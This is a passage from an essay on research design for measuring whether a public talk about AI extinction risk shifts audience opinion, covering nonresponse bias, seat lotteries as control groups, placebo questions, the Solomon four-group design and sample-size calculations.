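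Baker and colleagues accept that a well-chosen statistical model can sometimes correct for who took part in a volunteer sample, provided the researchers state its assumptions and test them. They exclude convenience samples, which consist of whoever is easiest to reach, because no theory connects the people in them to a wider population. They also note that psychologists routinely use volunteers to find out whether two experimental groups differ. A lottery among people who want to attend a talk can therefore be the basis for a sound experiment, even if those people are too unrepresentative for an opinion poll.

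Random samples have a milder version of the same weakness, because people can refuse to answer. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a national election poll by the New York Times and Siena College from summer 2024. Only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach took part. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of ±2.5 points. The next table shows how that result changes under different assumptions about nonrespondents.

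| Assumption about non-respondents | Estimated support for Trump |
|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower | 49.5% ± 5.1 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |

The last row is too pessimistic for most purposes, since hardly anyone believes that nearly all non-respondents could support the same candidate. But the table shows that when the response rate is low, conclusions from even a random sample depend heavily on what we assume about the people who didn't respond.

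That assumption is easier to defend for an election poll than for the Harvard audience. People refuse a pollster's call for many reasons, such as being busy or disliking surveys, and most of these are only loosely related to how they vote. People came to the Harvard talk because of its subject, which was also the subject of the survey.

The same calculation shows how much a Deliberative Poll's estimate of informed public opinion depends on assumptions about the people who did not attend. In Manchester, interviewers obtained first answers from 74% of the sample they tried to interview, so with no assumption about the rest, the range for any initial percentage is 26 points wide. Only about 26% of the sample attended and gave final answers, so the range for final percentages is about 74 points wide. If 60% of the participants supported a policy at the end of the weekend, support among the whole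 sample, had everyone attended, could have been anywhere from about 16% to 90%.

That range is probably much too wide, since Luskin and colleagues found that the people who stayed home had started with opinions similar to the participants'. An event survey provides no comparable evidence about people who didn't attend.

Finally, none of these designs can establish that the views are correct. An audience's reaction would be evidence about the danger only if audiences could tell good arguments from bad ones. AI Impacts' participants rated the placebo argument relatively highly, which is some reason to doubt that they can.

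### Affordable repairs

An organiser with more applicants than seats can fix many of these problems cheaply:

1. Before registration opens, publish a dated plan that names the main question, the method of analysis and the rules for excluding answers. This is called preregistration, and it makes it harder to pick the most impressive of several results later.
2. On the registration form, ask everyone how much they have heard about the arguments, and include two or three factual questions as a check.
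3. Ask a random half of the applicants to estimate the extinction probability at this stage. The other half skip the question.
4. Draw the ticket holders by lottery, and promise the losers a later session or a recording.
5. Survey winners and losers on the evening of the talk. Add a placebo question about a danger that the talk will not mention, such as an asteroid impact.
6. Survey everyone again a few weeks later, and release the recording only after that.
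7. Compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who did not turn up.

The lottery for seats matters most, because the losers form a control group of people who were just as keen to attend. Campbell and Stanley mention a successful 1950s example in which a lottery decided who took a remedial reading course immediately and who waited until the next term. They warn that people on a waiting list may drop out, so the organiser should offer the losers a reason to answer the survey, such as a guaranteed seat next time.

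The seventh step makes the measured effect smaller, but it preserves the benefit of the lottery, which Meta's forum partly lost by comparing only the people who came. The organiser should also compare the two groups directly. Campbell and Stanley describe a common error: researchers test each group separately, find a significant change among the participants but not among the controls, and conclude that the treatment worked, even though the difference between the two changes may easily be due to chance.

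Researchers can check whether the first question affects the result by letting a random half of participants skip it. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience that watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, right after taking a 100-item test about antisemitism. The test might prepare some people to notice a message they would otherwise have missed while enjoying the love story, and the film would then appear more persuasive than it is for an ordinary audience. The few experiments available to Campbell and Stanley found either no such effect or a small one in the opposite direction.

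This arrangement is called the Solomon four-group design. The table shows invented results for average extinction probability after a talk.

| | Answered the question beforehand | Skipped it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 57% | 55% |
| Lottery losers | 52% | 51% |

In this example, the talk raised estimates by 5 points among people who had answered the question before and by 4 points among people who had not, so answering beforehand increased the talk's effect by 1 point. Answering beforehand also raised the losers' estimates by 1 point, which is a testing effect.

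The placebo question helps with demand effects, which a lottery cannot remove. If the winners' estimates for asteroids rise as much as their estimates for AI, the talk has probably made them gloomier in general or more willing to give high numbers. If only the AI estimates rise, both explanations become less likely. However, someone who wants to please the speaker may know to raise only the AI estimate. The survey a few weeks later provides a second check, since people have less reason to please a speaker they no longer remember well.

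If there are seats for everyone, a ticket lottery is impossible, but the organiser can still divide the audience at random and ask one half the extinction question just before the talk and the other half just after it. Each person answers only once, so a testing effect cannot occur, but this method needs many more people.

### How many people an event needs

Suppose an organiser wants to detect an effect of δ points by comparing the average change among winners with the average change among losers. If individual changes have a standard deviation of σ, the number of people needed in each group is:

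n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. For an effect of 6 points, about the size of the Harvard shift, and a standard deviation of 15:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 36 = 98

The organiser therefore needs about 98 winners and 98 losers who answer both surveys. This assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, which is sensible. If all 35 people at Harvard who changed their answers had moved by 20 points, the standard deviation would have been about 11, and a few larger changes would have raised it.

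The number needed depends heavily on the design and on the size of the effect.

| Design or aim | People who must answer |
|---|---|
| One audience surveyed twice, no control group, 6-point change | 49 |
| Winners and losers, 6-point effect | 98 in each group |
| Winners and losers, 3-point effect | 392 in each group |
| Half the audience asked before the talk and half after, 6-point effect | 392 in each group |
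| Winners and losers, 6-point difference between the effects on newcomers and others | 196 in each of four groups |

The fourth row assumes that people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, because answers vary more between people than one person's answer changes during an evening. For the same reason, letting half of the applicants skip the first question reduces precision somewhat. At a small event it may be better to ask everyone the first question.

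Adding a control group raises the total in the first row from 49 people to 196, which helps to explain why organisers do without one. Without a control group, though, a survey of the 49 people can show only that their answers changed, not that the event caused the change.

Organisers of real events need to allow for people who drop out or don't turn up. At Harvard, only about half of the audience completed both surveys. At that rate, they would need roughly 200 winners and 200 losers to end up with 98 of each. If a fifth of the winners stay at home, the average effect among all winners falls from 6 points to 4.8, and the number who must answer rises from 98 to about 153 in each group.

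Surveying more lottery losers can partly make up for a hall with few seats. Sixty winners and about 270 losers give the same statistical power as 98 of each, but with fewer than about 50 winners, no number of losers is enough to reach that power.

A speaker on a book tour could reach these numbers by holding the same lottery in several cities and combining the results. Repeating the lottery would also show how much the effect varies from one audience to the next. A single lottery measures the effect of one particular evening, because everyone in the hall hears the same jokes and the same awkward question from the audience.
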